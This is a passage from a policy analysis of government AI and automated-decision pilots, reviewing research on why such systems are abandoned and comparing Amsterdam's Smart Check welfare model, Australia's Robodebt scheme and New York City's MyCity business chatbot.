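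One argument against exempting pilots from the seven practices is that a claimant who wrongly loses a payment is no better off because only three offices use the tool. Officials also know least about the system during a pilot. If each of the ten pilots makes 500 decisions and 1% of them are wrong, 50 people lose money they were entitled to. If the seven practices would have prevented all of those errors, the department has saved £640,000 by skipping them, or £12,800 for each person wronged. With an error rate of 0.1%, it has saved £128,000 for each person wronged. Many people would accept the exemption at the lower error rate and reject it at the higher one, but the department does not know which rate applies until the pilot has produced results.

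The conditions also protect claimants less than they appear to. The opt-out applies only "when possible", and in fraud detection it rarely is, for the same reason that consent fails in Europe. The main safeguard is therefore the certificate from the chief AI officer, who is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency.

Much of the disagreement goes away if officials treat the seven practices separately. A right to appeal, human review and basic training do not depend on the pilot's results, cost relatively little and directly protect the people in the trial. A benefits department already has an appeals process, which OMB allows it to extend to decisions made with AI. An impact assessment with measured benefits can wait until the pilot has results. OMB's phrase "where practicable" permits this division but does not require it, so a careless agency can still decide that offering claimants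 an appeal from the first day is not practicable.

It is harder to decide when the exemption should end. A certificate that lapsed after, say, nine months would force somebody to send the tool through the gate, extend the exemption or stop the pilot. Sound tools delayed by a slow purchase would need another provision, perhaps a second certificate that the officer could sign only after seeing the pilot's error figures. An expiry date is easy to write into a rule, but it would also need an official outside the project with the authority to switch the tool off. At the IRS, a date set by OMB passed while deployed systems still lacked their assessments.

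## Why AI systems were cancelled and at what stage

Researchers have used news reports, court papers and surveys to study why owners dropped AI systems, and their findings depend heavily on the source. Most of the cancelled systems that reached the press were already in use when they were stopped, and their critics objected to discrimination or surveillance. Developers describing projects that never made the news mostly cite poor data, changed priorities and a lack of money or time.

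### Two samples of abandoned systems

Chappidi and Singh collected both kinds of case. They first read about 160 academic papers, industry reports and pieces of journalism, and sorted the reasons for giving up on AI into six groups. Then they searched the AIAAIC Repository, a crowdsourced public database of AI incidents and controversies, which had 2,109 entries in October 2025. In 143 of them, the note on how the owner responded included a word such as "suspension", "scrapped" or "withdrawal". The researchers discarded 52 that did not involve an AI system or whose owner had only changed the system or later brought it back, which left 91 abandoned systems, some public and some private.

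For the second sample they surveyed people who commission, build or monitor AI, whom they recruited through LinkedIn, mailing lists and workshops. The 28 usable responses described 12 systems that an organisation had abandoned, and five that it had continued although the respondent thought it should have stopped. A case can have several reasons:

| Kind of reason | Examples | Database cases (of 91) | Survey cases (of 17) |
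|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | Discrimination, loss of privacy, misinformation | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback from outside the project team | Protests, expert criticism, objections from staff | 45 | 8 |
| Law and regulation | Data protection, liability | 37 | 1 |
| Development problems | Poor data, weak performance, no way to run a proper test | 23 | 14 |
| Organisational dynamics | Changed priorities, no senior sponsor | 10 | 9 |
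| Limited resources | Cost, computing power, expertise | 4 | 9 |

These figures come from the summary table in the paper. The paper's text gives slightly different counts, with 48 database cases for feedback, 38 for law, 26 for development problems and 3 for organisational dynamics. The differences do not change the overall picture.

The two samples also differ in when the systems stopped. Owners abandoned 77 of the 91 database systems (85%) after deployment, and about five each at the proposal and pilot stages. Of the 12 abandoned systems in the survey, one had been deployed. Two others ended while the team was retraining the model, which could have been before or after launch. The other nine ended earlier, for example when the team could not collect the data it wanted.

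Chance cannot explain the gap on ethical concerns between the survey and the database. If the 17 survey cases were a random sample, the true share with ethical concerns could be from about 4% to 43%, but the share in the database is 89%. How the researchers found the cases could explain much of the gap. AIAAIC exists to record harm and controversy. Journalists who write about a biased system usually can't see its budget, while its developers know the budget but may be reluctant to say the project was unfair.

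The stated reason for a cancellation can also leave out another one. Stanford University took its language model Alpaca offline after critics raised concerns about misinformation, but its spokesperson publicly cited only the cost of keeping it running. The Italian government used an algorithm to assign teachers to schools, and an audit report criticised it as bombastic, redundant and not built to be maintained. Chappidi and Singh trace its end to a lack of technical expertise, which made it impossible to evaluate the system, including whether it was fair.

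One survey case relevant to government pilots was a chatbot for people applying for public assistance, which its owner dropped after deployment. The respondent cited misinformation and overreliance on the chatbot, along with shifting priorities, low take-up in the pilot and the lack of a defined measure of success. It is impossible to say whether the safety concerns alone would have ended the project. Most respondents reported no set process for deciding whether to go ahead with a system, so few of these projects can have had to pass anything like a safety review before proceeding.

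### What incident databases miss

Two other databases, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor, also depend largely on news reports. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters between a harm and its entry in such a database. The harm has to be detectable, somebody has to recognise AI as the cause, and somebody has to record it. The record then has to reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

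A harmful pilot can drop out at any of these filters. It affects few people, a supervisor may correct its mistakes, and the only record may be an internal email. Because the filters work one after another, modest differences at each one compound into a large difference at the end. Suppose that owners stop 1,000 harmful systems during pilots and another 1,000 after deployment. If each filter lets through 90% of the deployed cases that reach it, 531 of them end up in the database. If each lets through 57% of the pilots, only 34 do. That is about 15 deployed systems for every pilot, almost exactly the ratio that Chappidi and Singh found, even though owners stopped as many harmful systems during pilots as after deployment.

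The pass rates in this example are invented, but there is evidence that the stage figures are skewed. Deployed systems made up 34% of the retirements that researchers traced in the US federal inventory, which does not depend on complaints or news coverage, compared with 85% of the abandonments in AIAAIC.

Incidents in the media tend to be surprising or controversial, and the AI Incident Database is not a representative set of AI harms, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). According to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), companies probably under-report problems they find in design and testing, partly because nobody requires them to publish those problems, and databases built around single events tend to miss harm that accumulates slowly. For example, a claims tool that sends slightly too many older people for review every week could run for years without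 producing a recorded incident.

AIAAIC's incidents are also skewed geographically. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that 46.9% came from the United States and 6.5% from Britain. Chappidi and Singh's 91 cases may therefore reflect American courts, newspapers and campaign groups more than those elsewhere.

Judging pilots as a safeguard requires knowing what share of harmful pilots officials stopped. Neither the database nor the survey counts harmful pilots, so the roughly five abandoned pilots in the database could be five out of six harmful ones or five out of 500. The earlier example of 100 pilots also depends on the stop rate for harmless systems, which neither source provides.

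### Sixty-one public systems

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) is the largest government-only collection of paused or cancelled automated decision systems, meaning technology that helps or replaces human decision-making. This category is broader than AI and includes programs that simply match records. The team, from the Data Justice Lab, a research group that studies how institutions use data about people, searched news and government documents, asked experts in several countries, and studied 12 cases in depth, with 23 interviews. They found 61 systems: 33 in North America, 11 in continental Europe, 10 in Britain, and 7 in Australia and New Zealand.

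Of the 61 cases, governments cancelled 3 systems during development, 9 after a pilot or test and 31 after putting them into use. The other 18 were bans or moratoriums imposed before any known use, nearly all of them on facial recognition. Excluding those bans, 72% of the systems were cancelled after going into use and 21% after a pilot. The pilot share is much larger than in AIAAIC, perhaps because the team asked experts as well as reading the news. The team coded the bans as pre-emptive but warned that some police forces may already have tried the technology through outside suppliers.

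The team also counted the factors behind each decision, on average more than two per system:

| Factor | Systems (of 61) |
|---|---|
| Official doubts about whether the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Official concern about privacy, fairness or discrimination | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
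| Political intervention | 8 |
| Purchasing or ownership | 6 |
| Company withdrew the product | 3 |
| Other | 5 |

Officials' doubts about whether a system worked were more than twice as common as their concerns about its fairness. The two are hard to separate, because a fraud detector that does not work flags honest people as suspects. But a system that sorts meeting notes badly mostly wastes money. The 31 cancellations over effectiveness therefore include some that protected the public and possibly some that only saved money, and the tally does not distinguish them.

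The table has no category for running out of money, although nine of the 17 cases in Chappidi and Singh's survey involved limited resources. News outlets seldom report that a department has lost its budget for a tool. The research behind the table also ended in September 2020, so it does not cover the later chatbots and drafting assistants, many of which are easy to buy and drop.

Outside pressure was common when governments cancelled systems already in use. Of the 31 systems cancelled at that stage, 17 had attracted critical media coverage, and 18 had faced an official review or a legal challenge. Reviews by oversight bodies nearly always coincided with critical press coverage. In Canada, the privacy commissioners began investigating the facial recognition company Clearview AI after journalists reported on it. In other cases, it is often unclear which came first, and audits may have prompted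 some of the coverage.

The figure of 19 legal actions could mislead, because nine of them were city council votes for bans. The rest were lawsuits and formal complaints, which could take years. Australia's "robodebt" scheme, which wrongly told welfare recipients that they owed money, ran for nearly four years despite official reviews, press coverage and legal challenges.

### How outside campaigns stop a system

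Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) studied this outside pressure in *The Fall of an Algorithm*. They searched three incident databases, consulted campaigners and other researchers, and selected 40 campaigns against algorithms that people regarded as harmful. About two-thirds of these targeted systems that public bodies used or planned to use. In 24 of the 40, the owner had abandoned the algorithm by the time of the study.

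The 60% success rate (24 campaigns) can't be generalized to all campaigns, because the researchers chose cases that had plenty of public documents. They also counted a product as abandoned if any one of its users had dropped it. They defined abandonment as stopping because of actual or potential harm, so the study can't show how common purely practical stops are.

The researchers divided the campaigns into six phases, which may overlap, repeat or not happen at all. Arkansas had an algorithm called RUGS that set the number of hours of home care for disabled people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. It illustrates all six:

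- *Discovery.* In 2016 nearly half of the recipients had their hours cut sharply, and nobody at the state agency could explain to one of them why.
- *Diagnosis.* Legal aid lawyers sued and obtained evidence that the algorithm gave too few hours and ignored some medical conditions.
- *Dissemination.* The press reported on the cuts.
- *Dialogue.* Officials defended the algorithm as more objective than human assessors and pointed out that some people had gained hours.
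- *Decision.* A state court invalidated the algorithm.
- *Death.* The state moved to a different assessment tool in 2019. Three plaintiffs later received $460,000 in a settlement, while hundreds of other people in a similar position received nothing.

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) followed up many of the same campaigns and recorded how long each dispute lasted. Of its 43 cases, 16 ended at least partly in abandonment. Companies or private institutions owned nine of the abandoned systems, and six of those disputes ended in the year they began. Public bodies owned the other seven. Only one of those disputes ended as quickly, and their median length was three years. The sample is small and the durations include arguments about compensation after the systems were switched off, but the difference is large.

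Johnson and colleagues suggest several reasons for the slow cases. Users of a company's chatbot can see its mistakes and post them online, whereas people whom a government scores often don't know they have a score. Pittsburgh ran a predictive policing pilot for 20 months before the public learned of it from an academic paper. Outsiders also struggle to test a system that only officials can operate. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers worked around this by having nurses fill in assessments for 1,200 home care patients, which let them estimate what a planned eligibility algorithm would do.

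To cancel an algorithm, officials also need a replacement. In August 2020 England's exam regulator used an algorithm that lowered nearly 40% of A-level grades. The government withdrew it within days, partly because it could use the grades teachers had already estimated. When courts ruled against algorithms that decided who could get care, officials had to rush to design a new process.

Going to court is the slowest route. Disabled people in Idaho sued in 2012 over the formula that set their care budgets, which the state called a trade secret. Their lawyers spent about 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to reach a settlement, in which the state agreed in 2017 to replace the formula. In March 2025 a court held the state's health department in contempt for failing to do so and appointed an official to supervise it. The department had still not finished replacing the formula in 2026.

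If these explanations are right, a pilot should be the easiest system to abandon, because staff still remember the old method. But it is also the hardest for outsiders to find out about, so the pressure that ends national systems may never build up. Oregon dropped a child welfare tool two weeks after an Associated Press story, but by then it had been piloting the tool for four years.

Public pressure can also stop a tool that deserved to continue. New Zealand's health service used a tool that ranked patients on surgical waiting lists partly by ethnicity, to offset unequal access to care. A political party and some doctors called it racial discrimination. A review found the tool ethically justifiable, but in August 2024 the health service said it would stop using it and that clinical need should come first. Whether the tool should have continued depends on how one thinks patients should be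 prioritised, which a pilot cannot settle.

### Systems that come back

Some systems that appear in these studies as stopped, or as targets of a ban, have since returned. Most of the cases that researchers have documented involve government:

| System | Owner or user | What stopped or limited it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home care eligibility algorithm, Missouri | State government | Delay after legal aid groups and an audit found errors | In use by October 2024 |
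| Facial recognition on the São Paulo metro | Public transport operator | A judge suspended it in 2022 | A higher court overturned the suspension that October |
| HessenDATA police analysis software, Germany | Police in the state of Hesse | The constitutional court struck down its legal basis in 2023 | The state rewrote the law the same year, and a civil rights group filed a new complaint |
| Facial recognition in San Francisco | City police | A city ban in 2019 | In 2024 voters let police adopt surveillance tools and seek approval within a year |
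| Clearview AI in New York | City police | The force's own ban in 2020 | In 2024 a fire marshal secretly ran a search for the police |
| "Safe City" video surveillance, Malta | National government | Officials stopped the programme | They appointed a new board to oversee it years later |
| PredPol crime prediction | Company selling to police forces | Los Angeles and other cities ended their contracts | The company changed its name, and another firm bought its technology in 2023 |
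| Self-driving cars, Arizona | Uber | The company suspended them in Tempe | It continued to run them in Pittsburgh |

A system can return because someone has fixed it, which may be a good result. Pi and colleagues report that fewer people in Missouri have lost coverage than first projected, though legal aid lawyers still represent some who did. The delay may have given officials time to correct mistakes, or the projections may have been too high. In São Paulo, the court relied on a public security exemption in the data protection law, so the system could return without becoming more accurate or fairer.

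PredPol's history shows that one city's cancellation may do little for people elsewhere, because the supplier keeps the product and can sell it to the next buyer. Suppliers also have little financial reason to withdraw a product. In Arkansas, the state paid the whole settlement, with no contribution from interRAI, which developed the algorithm. A police force that stopped using a tool because of biased results could warn others by publishing those results, but Johnson and colleagues found that few owners gave any public reason for stopping.

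The studies probably undercount reinstated systems. Chappidi and Singh removed these systems from their sample. They discarded 52 of the 143 entries that mentioned a suspension or something similar, but the paper does not report how many of the 52 had been reinstated, so reinstated systems could make up to about a third of the 143. Some of the remaining 91 may also have been reinstated without anyone updating the database.

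Cancellations for practical reasons may be especially easy to reverse, since a new budget or manager can remove the obstacle. Many of Chappidi and Singh's respondents expected their organisations to return to the abandoned projects. The respondent who described the public assistance chatbot said the organisation might reconsider it with "better employee bandwidth". More staff might help the team deal with misinformation and overreliance, but they might also just let the organisation bring back the same chatbot.

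Chappidi and Singh recommend that organisations write down what would have to change before they revive an abandoned system. For the claims tool, one page could be enough. If the board ended the pilot for lack of money, it would also record there that the tool had sent too many older claimants for review, and that nobody should restart it until a new test showed the problem was fixed.

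## Three trials that produced warning signs, and what was decided

Most cancelled systems leave little public record beyond a database entry or a news story. For three trials, outsiders later obtained the code, emails or test results, which make it possible to trace what officials knew and when. All three trials showed early signs of trouble. Amsterdam dropped its system after a three-month pilot. Australia expanded its system, which had covered about a thousand people, until it was sending 20,000 letters a week. New York left its chatbot online for almost two years after journalists published its mistakes.

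### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Caseworkers in Amsterdam check applications for welfare and send doubtful ones to an investigator, who can ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. The city wanted a model called Smart Check to do that first check. It scored each application using 15 facts about the applicant and sent those that scored above 0.56 to an investigator. The 15 facts did not include gender or ethnic background, though the designers knew that other facts could act as substitutes for them. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, have more of the investigations end in rejection, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than its caseworkers.

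The most detailed account is Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by a group of investigative journalists. Amsterdam gave them its code and documents as soon as they asked. Rotterdam, by contrast, told them it had never tested whether its own fraud model singled out vulnerable groups. Data protection law prevented Amsterdam from sharing individual records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests and returned the totals. Staff could not reproduce all of their earlier results exactly, but the journalists saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers.

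The first test put no applicants at risk. The city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and its experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the people concerned. Lighthouse published these rates for the first version of the model:

| What the rate measures | Dutch citizens | Other nationalities |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
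| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags, out of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags, out of applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was biased against people without Dutch citizenship by three of the four measures, and against Dutch citizens by the second. The city chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly. By that measure, people without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

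No adjustment could have made all four measures equal. Let *w* be the share of a group's applications that deserve investigation, *d* the share of the model's flags that are wrong, and *t* the share of deserving applications that the model catches. The chance that the model flags somebody whose application is in order is then

[*w*/(1 − *w*)] × [*d*/(1 − *d*)] × *t*.

The rates in the table imply that *w* was about 47% for Dutch citizens and 60% for others, so the first factor is 0.89 for Dutch citizens and 1.48 for others. Even with identical *d* and *t*, a blameless non-Dutch applicant would have been 1.7 times as likely to be flagged as a blameless Dutch one. The 60% may itself be unfair, because it depends on caseworkers' judgments about which applications looked suspicious.

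The city tried to correct the bias by changing how much each past case counted in training. Cases worth investigating counted for more if the applicant had a Western nationality and for less if the applicant had a non-Western one. For harmless cases, the weighting was reversed. On past applications this nearly removed the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities, but it widened a gap between full-time parents and other people, which the city had not tried to correct.

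According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city consulted a council of welfare recipients, the people the system would judge, and the council sharply criticised the project. A summary of Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) says the same council gave valuable input on the design. Both accounts could be true. The city went ahead with the trial.

### The live pilot and its end

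From June to August 2023 the model screened every incoming application, and its flags now led to real investigations. New biases appeared, mostly against the groups the first version had favoured. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch citizens were more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants. Investigations increased, although the city had wanted fewer, and investigators were hardly more likely to find a problem than under the old method.

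Part of the decline arose because more than half of the cases in the training data were worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of applicants. Suppose that 70 of 1,000 applications deserve investigation, and that the model performs as the first version did for Dutch citizens, catching 44% of the cases that deserve it and wrongly flagging 26% of the rest. It would flag 31 people correctly and about 240 wrongly, so 11% of its flags would be right, compared with 60% in the test. The pilot may not have gone that badly, but Lighthouse also concluded that the threshold of 0.56, which would have been easy to raise, was too low.

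The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though chance may account for some of it. If the true rates of wrongful flagging were 14% for men and 17% for women, a trial would need about 2,300 people of each sex to detect the gap reliably, and three months of one city's applications may not include that many. The rise in investigations is firmer evidence, because it concerned the tool's main purpose and did not depend on comparing small groups.

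Amsterdam had promised in the Dutch government's algorithm register to decide after the pilot whether the new method was better for its citizens. In late November 2023 the city announced that it would shelve Smart Check. By then, according to a story on the Pulitzer Center's site, it had put "a vast amount of time and money" into the project, and the city's own pilot had shown that the system was neither fair nor effective. This is one of the few documented cases in which a public body ended an AI pilot because of its results, and bias was among the reasons.

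### Robodebt's arithmetic

Robodebt was an automated system, without machine learning, that Australia's Department of Human Services used to find and recover overpaid benefits. Its central step was to divide each recipient's yearly pay, as reported by employers to the tax office, evenly across the fortnights of the year. The department then compared the result with what the recipient had declared at the time.

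Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and lived on benefits with no other income for the other half. Their earnings for the year total A$13,000, an average of A$500 a fortnight. The system would treat the person as having A$500 of undeclared income in every fortnight on benefits, although every declaration was correct. By law, entitlement depended on what a person actually earned in each fortnight.

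The department had compared such records before, but its staff used mismatches only as a reason to look further. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year and could ask employers for details. Under the new scheme, the department planned 866,857 reviews covering three past years, mostly online. Recipients had to prove the figure wrong, or the department could treat the average as their income and demand repayment. Ministers expected the package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mainly through this measure, according to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

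The department had already tested the use of averaging to calculate debts. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), a 2014 analysis found that just over 95% of debts calculated this way differed from the amounts staff had worked out by hand. Some of the differences may have been small or in the recipient's favour, but a department cannot fairly demand payment when it gets nearly every debt wrong.

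At about the same time, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, asked its own lawyers about the idea. In November 2014 they advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, from the Law Society Journal, reports that there was no evidence that this advice reached the Department of Human Services at the time. But policy officials there received the objection in writing from their counterparts in January 2015.

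### A pilot after the decision

Officials dealt with the objection by removing the words "averaging" and "smoothing", and the need for new legislation, from a draft briefing for ministers. The version that the Minister for Social Services signed on 20 February 2015 did mention that legislation would be needed, but did not make clear that averaging was the reason. By March, the proposal for Cabinet stated that the measure needed no legislation and would not change how income was assessed. Cabinet's budget committee approved it on 25 March.

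The pilot began in April, according to the outline published by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Cabinet had therefore approved the scheme and its expected savings before the trial produced any results. A trial that starts after the decision can still improve the details, but to stop the scheme, somebody would have had to tell ministers that money they were already counting on would not arrive.

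The Canberra Times' *Robodebt rolled out despite pilot problems* reported from the Royal Commission's hearings that the department wrote to 1,000 people, and that 58% of those sent a debt letter did not respond. In an email that May, a director in the compliance branch suggested that people who had not responded were "satisfied with the information in the letter". He later accepted that they might not have received it. Since the debts went back as far as five years, many people had moved or stopped checking their online accounts.

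Officials could have combined this result with the 2014 analysis. If 58% of recipients do not reply and about 95% of averaged debts are wrong, 20,000 letters could produce up to 11,000 wrong debts each week. The true number would be lower, because some mismatches would not lead to a debt, but even a tenth of that would be about 1,100 wrong debts a week.

Staff could easily have checked the debts by picking ten of the roughly 580 silent cases and asking the employers for payslips. Even if only half of the averaged debts had been wrong, the chance of finding all ten correct would have been about one in a thousand. The problem was common enough for a very small pilot to reveal it, as long as somebody checked the debts against the correct amounts.

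The department released the online system to limited numbers in July 2016. In September, after a final group of around 1,000 people, it began sending 20,000 letters a week. Nobody had properly evaluated the pilot, and staff were not due to test the screens with users until 2017. The letters left out the compliance team's telephone number because the department wanted people to respond online. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the system.

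### Checks that failed after the launch

Newspapers reported false debts that Christmas, and the department paused the system in January 2017. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported in April. One complainant, a student who had worked casually for several employers, had been billed A$4,386.09, which a manual check later cut to A$507.55. The Ombudsman criticised the lack of testing and the speed of the rollout, but accepted that the system could calculate debts accurately if its information was correct. The department had told the Ombudsman that complaints amounted to less than 1% of letters, although staff had not recorded some people's objections as complaints.

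Ministers then cited the Ombudsman's report as proof that the scheme was lawful, and the department restarted it. But officials had given the Ombudsman a false explanation of why the 2014 legal advice no longer applied. The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people whom the Royal Commission had referred, and published the results in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). It found that a senior official at Social Services had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman, and that a manager at Human Services had done so by misleading Social Services while the Cabinet proposal was being drafted. It cleared the other four. It did not refer either of the two for prosecution because there was not enough admissible evidence.

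The scheme continued until November 2019, two months after the government's top legal adviser concluded that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people. The Royal Commission blamed haste, pressure for savings and dishonesty, and found little interest in whether the scheme was legal.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that ministers receive any legal advice on whether a budget proposal needs new legislation along with the proposal. It also recommended a body to audit automated decisions. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government has since carried out the recommendations on the budget process and on how agencies answer the Ombudsman. Those changes would make it harder to hide a legal warning, but neither would require a department to wait for its pilot's results.

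### New York's business chatbot

New York City launched its chatbot in autumn 2023 as part of MyCity, a project to bring the city's online services together. The chatbot was built on Microsoft's AI service and answered business owners' questions using more than 2,000 official web pages. The city labelled it a beta, but anybody could use it, and the pilot had no end date or limit on the number of users.

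In March 2024 The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, and its partner THE CITY tested the chatbot with ordinary questions. Its answers included the following:

| Question | Chatbot's answer | The law |
|---|---|---|
| Can an employer take a share of workers' tips? | Yes | No |
| Can a shop refuse cash? | Yes | No, since 2020 |
| Must landlords accept tenants on rental assistance? | No | Yes, with some exceptions, since 2008 |

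The chatbot also failed to give the correct minimum wage. Its answer on rental assistance, which Quartz quoted, could have led a tenant to lose a home and a landlord to face a penalty. Nobody seems to have counted how many owners followed the advice, so the total harm is unknown.

City officials had expected better. That same month, the commissioner for small business told a panel that the chatbot had already earned trust, and that government could not risk losing that trust even once. A partner at the company that helped build the chatbot recalled that the commissioner's team always asked "How do we get to yes?" That is a reasonable question in sales, but a safety review must also be able to end in rejection.

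Mayor Eric Adams, who had called AI a once-in-a-generation opportunity when announcing the chatbot, admitted that its answers were "wrong in some areas", according to Brooklyn Eagle's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024), but kept it online so that staff could fix it. Julia Stoyanovich, a professor at NYU's engineering school, called this "reckless and irresponsible", according to NYU Tandon's piece of the same title.

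The city changed the warning on the page to tell users not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that when journalists then asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes. Such a warning also defeats most of the purpose of a service that officials had advertised as a source of trusted information.

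### What the city's auditor found

The city improved some answers and appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would take. In March 2025 it widened the range again, adding general city services. Nine months later, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) showed that there was little testing on record. The technology office supplied a one-page summary as evidence of testing in 2023. The office also had no plan to move the chatbot out of beta, so the pilot had stalled by this point.

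The auditors asked whether a restaurant could leave its trash five feet from its property line. The chatbot replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer when they asked again. Replacing "NYC" with "nyc" could also change the answer. The auditors noted that this sensitivity to wording would probably be hardest on people who have learning disabilities or speak English as a second language.

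The technology office and the auditors disagreed about how well the chatbot performed:

| Measure | Technology office | Comptroller |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | More than 95% | 84.8% to 92.7% in August 2025 |
| Negative feedback | About 2.25% of all responses | 71% of the people who left a rating |

The office's accuracy rate was higher because it divided by a different count of prompts. It also did not count answers that its own staff had marked as having "room for improvement". Both sides used the same feedback data. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, and 50 of the 70 people who rated an answer disliked it. The 71% figure probably overstates how many users were dissatisfied, since annoyed users are more likely to leave a rating. The 2.25% figure is worse, because it counts everyone who left no rating as satisfied. Australia's compliance director had made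 the same mistake about people who did not answer the debt letters.

The office rejected all seven of the audit's recommendations, including structured testing to find the chatbot's flaws, which it said it already did.

### How the chatbot ended

Zohran Mamdani became mayor in January 2026 and faced a US$12 billion budget gap. Asked what he might cut, he named the chatbot, which he called "functionally unusable" and said had cost around half a million dollars. He acknowledged that cutting it would not close the gap. A spokesperson said a member of the mayor's transition team had seen the journalists' reporting and suggested the chatbot as a possible saving, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). By 4 February the city had taken the chatbot down and posted a notice that its beta test had ended.

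Safety and money are hard to separate in this decision. Reports that the chatbot gave illegal advice brought it to the new mayor's attention, and he ended it as an example of waste. The evidence of harm had been public for 22 months by then, but the chatbot was ended only after the city changed mayors. If Adams had won another term, it would quite possibly still be running.

The city has not made this kind of check routine. A law passed in 2025 requires an office to assess the risks of the algorithms that city agencies use, and officials had said it would exist by June 2026. The budget includes US$1.4 million for six staff, but City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) found no sign of the office in July. Meanwhile, the city was expanding a pilot of AI traffic sensors. The city did not answer when the magazine asked whether it had found any other uses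 of AI inappropriate.

### The three trials side by side

| | Smart Check | Robodebt | MyCity chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria set beforehand | Fewer and better-aimed investigations, and an equal share of wrongful flags in each group; no known numerical pass mark | None that could stop the scheme; Cabinet approved it before the pilot | None that the city could show auditors; no plan for leaving beta |
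| Independent evaluators | Outside academics and consultants advised, but city staff measured the results; journalists checked them later | None during the pilot; the Ombudsman came after the launch and received false information | Journalists after about six months, the Comptroller after two years |
| Decision-maker's stake in continuing | Years of work and money | Savings already promised in the budget | High for Adams, who had launched it; none for Mamdani |
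| Publication of results | The city released code and test totals on request | Almost nothing until courts and the Royal Commission intervened | The press published the wrong answers; the city's figures came out in the audit |
| Decision | Ended three months after the pilot | Expanded, then ended after court cases | Kept and widened, then ended by a new mayor |

The most convincing explanation for the difference between Amsterdam and Australia is the timing of the decision. Amsterdam had not committed to full use when the results arrived, so officials could end the project by announcing that it had not worked. In Australia, the same announcement would have created a budget shortfall. A finance ministry can reduce this pressure by deciding, before a pilot starts, not to count the savings until the results are in.

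Amsterdam also checked whether the system's flags were correct, which the other two trials did not do properly. Its investigators looked into the applications that the model flagged and counted the false alarms. In Australia, a false debt counted as a success unless the person disproved it. New York's staff reviewed the chatbot's answers every week. The office's weekly report for August 2025 recorded no inconsistent responses, but the auditors found some by asking the same question twice.

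In New York, two mayors faced nearly the same evidence about the same chatbot and made opposite decisions, which is the closest thing to an experiment on how a decision-maker's stake affects the decision. This fits the advice to guard against escalation of commitment by letting somebody other than the sponsor decide. But Mamdani also had a stake, because he blamed Adams for the budget gap and the previous administration's faulty chatbot was a convenient example. An official who gains by ending a project could end a good one just as quickly, so the decision is better left to somebody who gains nothing either way.

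Publication probably mattered less than it seems to. New York's chatbot stayed online even after its errors were on the front page of a news site. Amsterdam's openness did let outsiders check its account, which nobody can do for SoKAT, the American suicide prevention tool. Lighthouse had also asked for Amsterdam's documents before the live pilot began, so the city's officials knew journalists would study the results. This may have made it harder to carry on with a disappointing system.

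Three cases cannot show which difference mattered most, because Amsterdam had clearer aims, better measurement, more openness and no savings already promised, and any one of these might have been enough. The systems also differed. A mid-sized city was testing a model, a national government was collecting debts, and a chatbot was giving advice that people were free to ignore.

The selection is also a problem. These trials have good records because they went wrong in public or because a city chose to be open, and most pilots lack such records. A fair test would also include careful trials that still let a harmful system through, and careless trials of systems that turned out to be sound. The three include neither, so they can show how a decision goes right or wrong, but not how often. The reasons for ending a trial can also be unusual. The British tools closed in spring 2026 ended mostly because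 priorities changed, not because of results like Amsterdam's.

### Did Amsterdam stop too soon?

A critic could read the Amsterdam case as a failure of oversight. The city built its model more carefully than most, published what it found, and then went back to using caseworkers. The city found that the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men, and apparently less likely to wrongly investigate foreigners than Dutch citizens. The model was biased in the same directions in the live pilot. If the city dropped the model for being unfair, it should have been at least as worried about the caseworkers.

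If the cut-off was too low and caused too many false alarms, staff could also have raised it and tried again for a few more months. No model can be fair on every measure when groups differ, so a city that insists on no gap at all will reject every model, even though it never holds its caseworkers to the same rule.

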